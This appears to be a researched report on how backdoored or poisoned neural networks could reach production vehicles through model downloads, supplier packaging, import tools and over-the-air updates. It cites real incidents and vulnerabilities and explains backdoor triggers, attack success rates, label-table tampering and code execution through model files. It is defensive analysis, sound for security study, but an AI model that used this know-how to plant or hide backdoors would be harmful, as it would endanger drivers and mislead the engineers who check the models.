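# Poisoned AI models in production vehicles: how they could spread through supplier software and over-the-air updates, and what could stop them

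## How does a pre-trained model get from a prototype into a production car?

A poisoned AI model is a neural network that someone has deliberately tampered with but that still does its normal job, so its users have little reason to suspect it. Cars now use many neural networks to read road signs, detect lanes and pedestrians, check whether the driver is watching the road and, in the newest vehicles, plan the car's path. Developers usually start from a pre-trained model, a network that someone else has already trained, and many of these are free to download. If that model is poisoned, the tampering may carry over into a supplier's product, and from there to every car that receives the product in an over-the-air (OTA) update, which is software the car maker sends to vehicles over a wireless network.

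Security engineers have long known that an attacker can reach many companies at once by compromising a vendor they all buy from. Machine-learning researchers have shown that a network can contain hidden behavior that ordinary tests miss. A model file raises both concerns. It moves through the supply chain like any software library, but even a patient programmer can't work out what it will do by reading it, as they could with source code.

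### Who writes a car's software

The car maker, or original equipment manufacturer (OEM), answers to regulators for the whole vehicle but writes only part of its software. Suppliers deliver much of the rest, often already installed in an electronic control unit (ECU), one of the vehicle's computers. A typical example is a camera unit with built-in sign recognition. Further up the supply chain, chip vendors sell the processor with a software development kit (SDK), which contains the libraries, tools and sometimes ready-made models that other developers need to use the chip. NVIDIA's DriveOS SDK, for example, bundles an operating system for cars with TensorRT, a tool that prepares neural networks to run on NVIDIA's processors.

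The division of work between these parties is changing. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes older cars in which each ECU has one function and its hardware and software are supplied together. Newer designs move the work to a central high-performance computer and a few controllers, one for each zone of the car. Third parties write software for these machines and help run the updates. The survey lists several uses of machine learning in such cars, including sensor fusion (combining the readings of several sensors into one picture), object recognition and intrusion detection on the car's internal network. A chip vendor can also write the driving software. The Mercedes-Benz CLA has a Mercedes-branded operating system, MB.OS, but its driver-assistance features run on NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software.

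### The route, step by step

Suppose a research team at a car maker wants to show that a camera could read traffic signs better than the product now in the company's cars. An engineer downloads a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers summarizing its contents. The encoder has 86 million parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training. The team adds one small layer that maps the encoder's 768 output numbers to 60 kinds of sign. That layer has 768 × 60 + 60 = 46,140 parameters, about 0.05% of the total, and the rest of the recognizer came from people the team doesn't know. The demonstration goes well, a supplier turns the prototype into a product, and two years later an update installs it in one million cars.

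Downloading a model doesn't change it. The publisher decides what is in the file, the hosting site delivers it, and the engineer picks which copy to take. The engineer has to choose carefully because popular models attract copies. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact page on the company's driving models, tells readers not to confuse third-party forks and ports on the hosting site Hugging Face with the company's own repositories. Opening the file can also put the engineer's computer at risk, regardless of what the model later does in a car.

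For the prototype, the research team trains only its own 46,140 parameters and leaves the encoder unchanged. The team controls this step, often under looser rules than those for production software, because nobody expects a demonstration to ship.

The supplier then adapts the model by fine-tuning or distillation. In fine-tuning, it trains the whole network further on its own sign images, which changes most of the existing weights only slightly. In distillation, it trains a smaller "student" network to imitate the outputs of the large one, the "teacher". The student can have entirely new weights, but it still learns its behavior from the teacher. Whether a hidden behavior survives either process has to be tested experimentally.

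Next, the supplier adapts the model to the car's chip in two steps, usually with the chip vendor's tools. The first, quantization, stores the weights at lower precision, which shrinks 86 million weights from 344 megabytes at 32 bits each to 86 megabytes at 8 bits each. The rounding slightly changes nearly every weight. The second, compilation, translates the network into the form that one particular chip executes, merging and reordering operations. Because these steps change the file, a checksum of the original download (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes) won't match the file in the car.

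The supplier packages the compiled model in an SDK or a complete ECU image, along with the code that resizes camera frames, the program that runs the network, and a table that maps output numbers to labels, such as 17 to "30 km/h". This step does not change the model's weights. The car maker may receive the whole package as a single binary, with no record of which encoder the model was built on.

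The car maker decides how to integrate the recognizer into the car, which determines how serious a misread speed limit can be. The error is a nuisance if the limit is only shown on the dashboard, but it changes the car's speed if cruise control follows the limit. The car maker also sets the confidence score the network's output must reach before other software acts on it, and decides whether map data can override that output.

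An approval authority, or a test organization working for it, then examines the vehicle or system and decides whether it may go on the road, without changing the model. Finally, the car maker signs the OTA update, and the cars check the signature and install it. This can put the same file in a million cars. A careful car maker uses a staged release, sending the update to a small part of the fleet first and to more cars only if nothing goes wrong. By this point a publisher, a hosting site, a research team, a supplier, a chip vendor and an authority have all been involved with the recognizer, and quite possibly none of them has seen every step.

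### Alpamayo, a real model on this route

Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of open models for automated driving, is a useful example because NVIDIA has described the route from download to car in unusual detail. These vision-language-action models take in camera video and text, and produce a planned path with a written explanation of it. The largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters according to NVIDIA, with 32 billion in a reasoning network and 2.3 billion in the part that produces the path. (Some sources give the total as 32 billion, which comes from the original press release of May 2026.) NVIDIA put the weights on Hugging Face on August 4, 2026. Nothing suggests that anyone has poisoned them.

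The license, OpenMDW-1.1, allows fine-tuning, derivative models and commercial redistribution. In its January launch announcement, NVIDIA (2026) presented the models as teacher models to fine-tune and distill "rather than running directly in-vehicle". In its August release post, NVIDIA described a "cloud-to-car workflow" in which a developer runs the large model in a data center, uses it to train a smaller one, and optimizes the smaller one for production vehicles.

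The Super model needs more memory than the in-car computer has. NVIDIA measured a peak of 72,115 mebibytes, about 75.6 gigabytes, with seven cameras and 16-bit weights. DRIVE AGX Thor, the in-car computer that NVIDIA names as the target for the students, has 64 gigabytes. Using the smaller models as teachers is more a product choice than a physical necessity, since the technical paper on the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1 reports successful tests in a car on city streets.

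According to the August material, NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and keeps that collection private, so downstream developers must rely on NVIDIA's account of what went into the model. The 1,700-hour public dataset is separate. NVIDIA recommends using the model to teach the small models that go into cars, label a car maker's own driving clips, and produce reference answers for grading the small models. If a team followed all of this advice, a fault in the downloaded model, such as poisoning, could affect both the small model and the test used to grade it.

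Since August, NVIDIA has added a model to the Alpamayo family that isn't just a teacher. Alpamayo 2 Edge, announced on October 21, 2026, has 2 billion parameters and is designed to run ten times a second on the in-car computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that the model is on Hugging Face and is meant for "real-time operation" on Thor. A developer can skip distillation with a model this small, so the downloaded weights could be used to drive the car after some fine-tuning and quantization.

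As of August, none of this was in customers' cars. On its fact page, NVIDIA described the interest of firms such as Lucid, JLR and Uber as "not the same as confirmed production deployment". On the same page, Marco Pavone, the company's director of autonomous vehicle research, warned against reading the downloads (more than 600,000 by then) as deployment. NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027.

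Named adopters appeared in the autumn. The Swedish truck company Einride (2026) plans to follow this route almost exactly by training Alpamayo further on its own freight data, distilling it, and running the result in "shadow mode", where the model computes decisions that the truck does not carry out. Einride then plans a live road evaluation in the second half of 2027, with its own safety architecture keeping full authority over the vehicle.

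Volvo Cars, the ride-hailing company Bolt and Mercedes-Benz have instead adopted Alpamayo Stack, NVIDIA's ready-made driving software, while the suppliers Aptiv, Valeo and Schaeffler build computers based on the matching hardware design. Bolt plans a fleet of at least 25,000 Lucid vehicles and also wants to put the software into cars from several other manufacturers. A model from one chip vendor could therefore reach the customers of many otherwise unrelated companies.

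Mercedes-Benz is furthest along, and its MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO shows the last steps, from regulatory approval to release. It steers, brakes and changes lanes along a whole navigation route while the driver stays responsible. Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany* lists Alpamayo Stack among the system's components. On November 20, 2026, Mercedes-Benz announced that Germany's vehicle authority had approved the system under UN Regulation 171, the international rule for such systems (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich get it from December, before a general launch in the first half of 2027. Selected California owners also start in December, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. Owners of compatible cars will be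 able to receive it by OTA update.

It is unclear whether that component contains the published weights, a student distilled from them or something NVIDIA trained separately. NVIDIA has described the models' role in different ways. At the January show, the company called them teachers, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also announced the CLA as the first passenger car "featuring Alpamayo", as NVIDIA reported at the time. An NVIDIA product page describes the model as "deployed" on the end-to-end part of its driving software, which works beside a separate, safety-certified part. All of these statements would be true if the car ran a model distilled from Alpamayo, but that is a guess. Potter noted in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* on October 23 that none of the European projects was yet running as a full commercial service. So as of late November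 2026, no company appears to have disclosed a customer car that runs a model made from the open Alpamayo weights, though that could change within weeks because the December programs are about to start.

### Three kinds of compromise

"Poisoned model" can mean different things, and a defense against one may do nothing about another.

Malicious code in the model file attacks the computer that opens the file. Some model formats can contain code as well as numbers, and a program that loads such a file may run that code. In the traffic-sign case, the computer at risk would be the engineer's workstation, or later the supplier's build server, long before the model reaches a car. NVIDIA distributes the weights of Alpamayo 1.5 as safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and a description of them, which removes most of that danger.

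A backdoor in the weights needs no code. It lies in the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so the file opens normally and passes a virus scan. An attacker can plant it by training the network on doctored examples (data poisoning) or by changing the weights of a finished model. Sghaier and colleagues cite data poisoning that corrupts the part of a driving system that predicts how vehicles will move. A supplier can compile, package and sign a backdoored encoder without knowing about the backdoor, and the signature will still be valid.

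An attacker can leave the network's weights clean and change the software around them: the code that prepares the camera frames, the program that runs the network, or the table of sign names. Changing the table, for example, could make a correct output for "30 km/h" reach cruise control as 80. Even a thorough inspection of the weights would find nothing. The opportunities for this attack come later on the route to production than for the other two, mostly at compilation, packing and integration.

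Code that runs on a build server can replace the weights or the surrounding software, so the first kind of compromise can lead to either of the others, but not the other way around.

### How to measure a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger is an input pattern or operating condition, such as a particular mark on a sign or a certain kind of light. A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input crafted to exploit mistakes a network makes even without tampering.

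Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces the output the attacker chose. The rate excludes inputs for which that output would be correct anyway.

Suppose the supplier tests the sign recognizer on 10,000 ordinary photographs. A clean version gets 9,810 right and a backdoored version 9,800. The difference of ten is too small to reveal the backdoor, because at this accuracy chance alone moves the count by about 14 either way (the standard deviation, √(10,000 × 0.98 × 0.02)). Someone who knows the trigger then shows both versions 1,000 photographs of 30 km/h signs that carry it. The backdoored version reads 940 of them as 80 km/h, an attack success rate of 94%. The clean version makes the same error on 5, or 0.5%. This background rate is worth checking in any study, because a mark that covers half a sign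 will confuse a clean network too.

Only cars that encounter the trigger are affected, so an attack success rate of 94% does not mean that 940,000 of the million cars misbehave. The number affected on a given day may be very small, or very large if the trigger is something common like rain.

A rate measured on single photographs also doesn't carry over directly to a moving car, which records each sign in many frames and may act only when most of them give the same result. If the frames were independent, a majority vote over five would raise a 94% rate to 99.8% and cut a 30% rate to about 16%. Successive frames of the same sign look much alike, so voting probably has less effect in both cases. It may still make a weak backdoor less effective on the road than in tests, but it will hardly weaken a strong one.

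### Why the prototype's choices last

In the traffic-sign case, an engineer chose the encoder for a demonstration, and nobody decided that it should go into a million cars. Each later step made the original choice harder to change.

The team's small final layer was trained on the 768 numbers that this encoder produces. Another encoder produces different numbers for the same photograph, perhaps more or fewer than 768, so the old layer won't work with it. The supplier has to repeat the training, quantization and compilation, then check again that the result runs fast enough on the chip. The new network's confidence scores will also differ, so the car maker must reset the thresholds it chose during integration. Because the new network will fail on different signs, the test drives and safety evidence for the old one mostly don't apply to it. Depending on the function, the approval authority may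 want to review the system again.

Vendors promise large savings on that last part, which suggests how much work it takes. In its October announcement, NVIDIA said that a data workflow Porsche is developing for the Volkswagen Group should reduce repeated physical test drives by up to 90% and shorten development cycles by up to 85%. These figures are a seller's forecasts. If they came true, replacing a base model would be much cheaper, and a car maker could act on weaker suspicions about the one it has.

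Licensing used to make developers pause before putting a prototype's model into a product. NVIDIA first released the Alpamayo models for research, so a team that built on them in the spring of 2026 would have needed new permission or a different model before selling anything. In August, NVIDIA extended the commercial license to the entire family, including older models, and described "a direct path from adaptation to deployment". The change is convenient for developers, but it removes one point at which someone would have had to ask where the prototype's model came from.

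Newer versions alone do not solve the problem. Alpamayo went through three generations in eight months, each with a different underlying reasoning network. A car program runs for years, and a supplier that validated its product on one generation has good reason to keep using that generation.

Even after a supplier replaces the model, the old one may still influence the new one. If the old model labeled the training clips, those labels remain in the dataset used to train its successor. In the traffic-sign case, a supplier warned about the encoder in the second year would have to retrain its model, test it again, and search its own data for anything the encoder had helped label or select.

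## Has a poisoned model reached cars this way?

There is no publicly known case of a backdoored neural network in a production vehicle. Attackers and security researchers have compromised other parts of the route such a model could take, though none of these cases involved a tampered model. Attackers have published malicious versions of a popular AI software package, and criminals have used a car entertainment system's own update program to install malware. Security researchers have started from a contractor's website and reached a command that changes the software in cars.

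### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

The lack of reported cases would be more reassuring if someone regularly checked the models in cars for backdoors. Car makers may not know which public model a supplier started from. An outside inspector would have to extract the network from the car and then recognize a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Accident investigators who found that a car had misread a sign could attribute it to ordinary error, because networks without backdoors misread signs too.

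An example with invented numbers shows how much the chance of discovery matters. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that at least one fleet runs a backdoored model at 10%. If such a case would have become public with 90% probability, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 1.1% ((0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9)). If it would have become public with only 5% probability, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%. Nobody knows the true probability of discovery, but with so little inspection it is probably closer to 5% than to 90%.

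There are better reasons to doubt that it has happened. Large open driving models are new, and the first customer cars built on them may still be weeks or months away, though smaller networks trained from public image encoders have had longer to reach cars. A criminal who wants money also gains little from a misread speed limit, and the incidents below suggest that weak passwords and insecure updaters offer easier ways into a vehicle. The argument about motive is weaker for someone who wants to cause crashes or hold a capability in reserve, since a hidden backdoor would suit both aims.

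### The developer's computer

Engineers who download a model usually also install software to work with it. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many language models through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran as part of its automated build process. The attackers had compromised the scanner, apparently stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials through it, and uploaded malicious versions straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. The source code in the public repository stayed clean. The malware searched each computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address chosen to look like LiteLLM's. PyPI's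 *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one such theft leads to others. The attackers used publishing tokens stolen from one developer to tamper with that developer's packages, and then stole from the people who installed them.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it blocked the package. LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would give about 258,000 in that time, so a little under half of the installations fetched the newest version automatically. Most of the rest asked for a fixed older version and were not affected. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer time fits the download count better, since 40 minutes at the usual rate would give only 68,000 installations even if every one fetched the newest version. Neither figure shows how many organizations lost secrets, because automated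 build systems download the same package repeatedly.

Neither organization names a car company among the victims. But if an engineer at a supplier installed one of these versions, it could have exposed the keys to the supplier's training servers and model storage. An attacker with those keys could then replace a model's weights. Nobody has reported weights being replaced, either in this incident or in the car industry.

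The attack also shows why a poisoned model would be harder to catch than malicious code. PyPI received its first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and 13 reports in all. Software that searches a disk and contacts an unfamiliar server leaves traces that an alert user can find. PyPI therefore recommends a "dependency cooldown", an installer setting that ignores packages published in, say, the last three days, so that others have time to discover problems. Waiting three days for a newly published model would probably help much less, because a dormant backdoor does nothing that users would notice and report.

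LiteLLM could also quickly check its previous 20 PyPI releases by comparing them with the matching source code, and it found no sign of tampering. Model weights have no readable source to compare them with. A checksum can confirm only that a copy matches the publisher's file. To check the file itself in the same way, someone would have to repeat the training, and publishers often keep the training data private.

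### Contractors and the car maker's servers

The security company Kaspersky audited a car maker in 2025 by attacking its public websites and a contractor's systems, starting without a car. According to Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025), the researchers found a previously unknown flaw in the contractor's public wiki, which gave them a list of users with scrambled passwords. Some of the passwords were weak enough to guess, and the researchers used them to get into the contractor's issue tracker. It contained details of the car maker's telematics system, the servers and in-car units that exchange data between the company and its vehicles, and a file with scrambled passwords for one of the telematics servers.

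A badly configured firewall had left some internal servers open to the internet. The researchers found a second contractor's credentials on one of them, which gave them full control of the telematics system. They could use the system's firmware update command to upload modified software to a car's telematics unit. They reached the CAN bus, the internal network that connects the car's computers, from that unit, and then the engine and transmission. Kaspersky says an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while the car was moving.

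The announcement doesn't name the car maker or give the size of its fleet or the number of cars the researchers tried this on. It says only that the weakness exposed all of the manufacturer's connected vehicles. This is still probably the most relevant case for the last part of the route. If the same kind of command can reach the computer that runs a driving model, an attacker can replace the model without breaching the supplier that made it. Tracing where a model came from wouldn't prevent that, because the contractor with the weak wiki may have had nothing to do with the model.

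In *Driving into the Unknown*, Yan, Crane and colleagues (2025) looked for similar weaknesses in seven systems from Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, SAIC, FAW-VW, Denza, the supplier Bosch, and Minieye, which makes driver-assistance equipment. They found 23 vulnerabilities.

Their longest attack, against Mercedes-Benz, began with physical access to a car's electronics. They extracted passwords and certificates stored in the software and used them to join the private mobile network that connects the cars to the company. They then took over a central server through a flaw in one of its services. They could operate door locks, ignition, headlights and windows from that server.

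Yan and colleagues write that this gave them control of about six million vehicles. They confirmed the attack on six cars, with the owners' consent, and the server they took over handled about two million accounts in their region. The six million figure is an estimate, based on public reports, of the number of connected Mercedes-Benz cars worldwide. Applying the attack to all of them is an extrapolation because, as they acknowledge, car makers often run separate servers for different regions and the same flaws may look different elsewhere. The problem is also an old one, since the official identifiers for the Mercedes-Benz flaws date from 2019, and all the companies fixed their flaws within a month of hearing about them.

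The Mercedes-Benz attack used functions the cars already had and installed no new software. The team's findings at Denza, a Chinese car brand, are closer to an attack through over-the-air updates. Weak passwords protected a service that could locate cars and send them firmware upgrades. Up to 1,591 vehicles were connected to it. The researchers also found a Denza database that required no password, and saw signs that someone else had already got into it. They do not say who that was or whether the intruder did anything to the cars.

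The only finding that directly involved machine learning was that Minieye had left images it used to train its models open to anyone on the internet. To poison the models, an attacker would have to change those images or add new ones, which Yan and colleagues don't report being able to do. They also excluded the AI systems that interpret a car's surroundings from their tests, so they could not have found a backdoor there even if one existed.

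### The updater in the car

The clearest real attack on a vehicle update system involved head units, the computers behind the dashboard screen that run navigation and music and sometimes control other functions. DoFun, a Chinese company, makes software and cloud services for Android head units. In June 2026, Kaspersky's analysts found an Android app with no user interface. Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car* (2026), published in August, traces the app to TWCore, DoFun's legitimate update program.

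TWCore downloads and installs the apps that a server specifies, including ones the head unit didn't have before. The attackers used this feature to install a small program called JarService. In every case Kaspersky observed, TWCore installed it without asking the driver for approval. JarService then downloaded more software in stages. Some of it clicked on advertisements to earn money, and some turned the head unit into a proxy, which let strangers send internet traffic through the car owner's connection. Kaspersky attributes the campaign with high confidence to MoYu Group, which has ties to the BADBOX network of infected Android devices.

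Nobody has published a count of infected cars. Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road* (2026) mentions DoFun's claim to serve more than 30 million vehicle owners, but that is the company's own figure for its customers. The web addresses from which TWCore downloaded JarService contain dates from November 2024 to June 2026. If these are upload dates, the attackers had been using the channel for about 19 months when Kaspersky noticed. DoFun has since told Kaspersky that it fixed the problems.

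Malware had infected car electronics before the DoFun campaign. VicOne's *How BADBOX-Linked Malware Turned Automotive Head Units into Proxy Nodes* notes that a BADBOX campaign described in March 2025 had already infected more than a million Android devices, including entertainment units sold separately from the car. Kaspersky claims only that DoFun is the first documented campaign with an infection method specific to head units.

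VicOne, a car security company, analyzed TWCore and found almost no protection against false commands. Every unit used the same built-in login for the message server and accepted unsigned commands, so an attacker who knew the login could send commands to the whole fleet at once. The messages were also unencrypted. TWCore checked downloaded files only against an MD5 checksum, which can reveal a damaged download but can't verify who made the file. The malware was stored under the same internet domain as the message server, so the attackers may also have had access to the servers of the company behind TWCore.

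An updater this permissive would presumably have installed a tampered model too. But a head unit usually has less influence over driving than the driver-assistance computer, and Kaspersky reports no attempt to affect how any car drove. The malware could download and run other code, so its operators could have used it for something else later.

DoFun isn't alone in checking updates poorly. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), a paper on assessing security risks in vehicles, describes a tested car in which a controller went ahead with an update even if the file's checksum was wrong. The researchers also found secret keys built into the car's communication unit, which let them intercept an update from the cloud and add malicious code.

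### The manufacturer's own access

A car maker that sends OTA updates already has the access that attackers in the other cases had to steal. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and Akershus county, examined this kind of access in August 2025. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, it put a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, cut off from outside networks.

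Ruter found that Yutong had remote access to the new bus's control systems for software updates and fault diagnosis. The operator warned that someone could "in theory" use this access to interfere with the bus (Newsday, 2025), but Ruter didn't report that Yutong had ever done so. A German outlet cited in electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) claimed the test had shown that 850 buses could be controlled and stopped from China, although Ruter had tested only one Yutong bus.

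Yutong disputes even the cautious version. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the manufacturer says that it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they cannot affect the systems that control the vehicle. Requiring approval would offer limited protection against a poisoned model, since the operator would have to know what was in the update before approving it.

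The Ruter test got attention because people distrusted the manufacturer, but honest manufacturers can also send out harmful updates, and some have released faulty ones by mistake. A model with an undetected backdoor would go out the same way.

### Which links have failed

The largest gap in the evidence is at the step from supplier to car maker, where there is no public example of a supplier passing on a deliberately poisoned model. Vulnerable supplier software has reached several car brands at once, as CyberScoop reported of the PerfektBlue flaws in a shared Bluetooth component, but those flaws were programming mistakes.

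These cases also give attackers a reason not to poison models. Anyone who can send modified firmware to a car, as Kaspersky's researchers could, has more direct ways to do damage. A backdoored model becomes attractive when the update system is well protected, because the car maker's own engineers would include it in an update that passes the checks. Better OTA security could therefore make poisoned models more appealing to attackers than they are today.

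In the table, "seen in an attack" means that real attackers did this outside a test, though not necessarily to a car.

| Link in the route | Evidence so far | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers publish a malicious version of a trusted download | Seen in an attack | LiteLLM; a software package rather than a model |
| Malicious code steals secrets from developers' computers | Seen in an attack | PyPI; no car company named as a victim |
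| Attackers change the weights or training data of a model intended for cars | Only argued | Yan and colleagues found exposed training images but report no changes to them |
| A backdoor survives fine-tuning, distillation or compilation | Shown by researchers | Laboratory experiments; no known case in a production program |
| A supplier delivers a backdoored model and the car maker accepts it | Only argued | No public case |
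| Attackers get from a contractor's systems to a firmware update command | Shown by researchers | Kaspersky; one unnamed car maker |
| Attackers control many cars through a central server | Shown by researchers | Yan and colleagues; confirmed on six cars |
| An updater in the vehicle installs software from attackers | Seen in an attack | Kaspersky and VicOne; DoFun head units, mainly for ad fraud and proxy services |
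| A manufacturer misuses its own update access | Only argued | Ruter examined the access and reported no misuse |
| A backdoor changes how a customer's car drives | Only argued | No public case |

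## What can a model file do to the computer that imports it?

Opening a model file can let an attacker run code on the computer, just as installing the malicious LiteLLM package did. Some model formats contain instructions, although engineers tend to treat a downloaded model as data. Some import tools fetch extra code along with the weights, and some have programming errors that a specially made file can exploit. The attacker's code runs before the network processes any images, and deleting the model afterwards doesn't undo what the code did.

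### What an import tool does

A car's processor usually can't run a downloaded model as it is. Model import, a feature of a software development kit (SDK), reads the file and converts it for a particular chip. Texas Instruments (TI), which makes processors for vehicles, publishes detailed instructions for its import tools. TI's *TIDLRunner* (2026) presents the newest, which converts models for vehicle chips such as the TDA4VH-Q1 and TDA54-Q1.

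The developer starts with a network in ONNX or TFLite, two file formats for moving models between tools. According to Texas Instruments' *Deep learning models*, the developer also provides a small set of sample images and the settings for preparing camera frames, such as the resolution and the order of the color channels. The developer converts the model on an ordinary PC or server, because the chip in that guide can't compile models itself. The developer therefore has to open an unfamiliar file on a development computer, even if the finished network will only run in cars.

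An import log for the TDA4VM chip, which a developer posted in the support thread *TDA4VM*, shows four stages. The tool first parses the file, reading the list of operations and their weights. It then simplifies the network by merging or replacing operations. Next, it runs the sample images through the network and records the range of values in each layer. Texas Instruments' *Compiling the Model* (2023) explains that the tool uses these ranges to convert 32-bit numbers to 8- or 16-bit integers. If a layer's values run from −4 to 4, for instance, 8 bits give 256 levels about 0.03 apart. Finally, the tool plans how the network will use the chip's memory.

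The result is a folder of files, which TI calls artifacts. One file encodes the network's layers, and another controls how the processor passes data to the accelerator, the part of the chip that runs the network. Two text files hold the settings for preparing images and the table of labels, so anyone with write access to the folder could change which label an output number stands for.

The developer's log also shows that an import can finish without producing a reliable model. The tool couldn't find the weights for one layer, so it filled the layer with random numbers. It couldn't find the sample images either, but it still wrote the output files and reported success. The cause was apparently a faulty setup rather than an attack, and the reply in the thread advised against trusting the files. A build script that checks only whether the output files exist would have accepted them.

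Texas Instruments (TI) also supplies ready-made models. Its *EdgeAI Model Hub* offers open-source networks prepared for its chips and lists automotive among the uses. The collection includes DINOv2, a family of public image encoders much like the one in the traffic-sign case. Some of TI's example scripts download a supported model automatically if the local file is missing, so an engineer may import a file without choosing its source.

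### Formats that contain instructions

Python programmers often save objects with pickle, a module that comes with the language. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a pickle file contains a small program for rebuilding the saved objects. Python runs this program when it loads the file. Normally the program recreates the model's weights and settings, but an attacker can make it do something else, such as copy passwords.

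PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training neural networks, stores its models with pickle. It now loads only weights by default, and if a user allows more, it runs only functions from an approved list. The problem persists because people still use older files and follow older habits. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and of others that exploited the same weakness a year later. It also describes a gap in Keras, another machine-learning library. Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode, but they still load files from older versions in the old, unsafe way, so an attacker can bypass the safe mode by using an old file format.

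The same kind of flaw can affect later steps. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24141* (2026), versions of NVIDIA Model Optimizer before 0.41.0, which can quantize models, could run an attacker's code while quantizing an ONNX model, because the tool rebuilt objects from an input file without proper checks. (A CVE number publicly identifies a security flaw.) A team that avoids pickle when downloading its model could still be exposed to this flaw when preparing the model for a chip.

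### Import tools that trust the publisher

A repository on Hugging Face can contain Python code as well as weights. Researchers include code for new kinds of network that the standard libraries don't yet support. Because the code comes from whoever published the model, the loading software normally doesn't run it unless the user gives permission.

NVIDIA NeMo, a framework for building and adapting AI models, granted that permission automatically. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) identifies several NeMo importers in which the setting was always on. If a repository contained Python code, these importers ran it without warning. Cherny's employer, the security company Cato Networks, reported the flaw in September 2025, and NVIDIA disclosed it in February 2026. *CVE-2025-33236* (INCIBE, 2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity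 institute, lists all NeMo versions before 2.6.1 as vulnerable.

Unit 42 found a less obvious way for a model to run code in NeMo and two research libraries, one from Salesforce and the other from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Models for these libraries come with settings that name the software components needed to build the network. The libraries passed these names to a configuration tool called Hydra, which would call any Python function, including functions that run commands on the computer. An attacker could therefore run code by editing the settings, without changing the weights.

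NVIDIA fixed this flaw in NeMo 2.3.2, and the other developers also changed their code. The flaw seems to have existed since at least 2020. Unit 42 had found no malicious models using the method by December 2025, though it counted more than 700 models in NeMo's format on Hugging Face.

The ONNX project's Python package had a different problem, CVE-2026-28500. One of its functions downloaded models from the code-hosting site GitHub, and it gave a warning and asked for confirmation before using an unofficial repository. According to NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, a "silent" option in versions up to 1.20.1 turned off both the warning and the request for confirmation. Programmers are likely to choose that option for automated builds, where nobody is present to answer.

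The function also compared each download with a checksum. But GCVE's *ONNX Untrusted Model Repository Warnings Suppressed by silent=True in onnx.hub.load()* (2026) points out that the expected checksum came from the same repository as the model. An attacker who controlled the repository could replace both, and the check would still pass. No patched version existed when NVD published the flaw in March 2026. The ONNX developers then removed the whole feature, and the first fixed version is the test release 1.21.0rc1.

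By itself, this flaw lets in a model from an untrusted source. According to NVD, an attacker could combine it with a second flaw to steal login keys and cloud credentials. OSV's *ONNX* describes a suitable second flaw, CVE-2026-34446, which lets a crafted ONNX model read other files on the computer that loads it.

### Errors in the code that reads the file

An ONNX file describes a network as a list of operations and numbers, so an import tool doesn't need to execute anything in it. But the tool has to reserve memory for the contents, and if it uses a false length or position from the file without checking it, it may write outside the reserved area and overwrite other data that the program needs. An attacker who controls what gets written can sometimes make the program run their own code.

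Security researcher Seiji Sakurai found two such errors in TensorRT, the conversion tool in NVIDIA's DriveOS SDK. Zero Day Initiative, a program that reports flaws to software makers, informed NVIDIA on April 15, 2026, and published an advisory on each error on August 24. *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) covers the first, in which TensorRT copied data into a fixed block of memory without checking that it would fit. *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Improper Validation of Array Index* (2026) covers the second, in the code for an operation that cuts out part of an array.

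Both attacks require someone to open a malicious file, and import tools are made to open files from elsewhere. In July, NVIDIA had published entries that appear to match the two flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24268* (2026) lists a memory error in TensorRT versions up to 10.16.1, and OSV's *CVE-2026-24268* (2026) gives 11.0 as the fixed version. For an array error, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24238* (2026) also lists every version before 11.0 as vulnerable. The August advisories don't mention CVE numbers, so the match rests on the similar descriptions and, for the memory error, a shared link to NVIDIA's security bulletin. Both flaws are rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no attacks using CVE-2026-24268 by July 15. The entries don't list DriveOS versions, so a supplier must check which TensorRT version its SDK contains.

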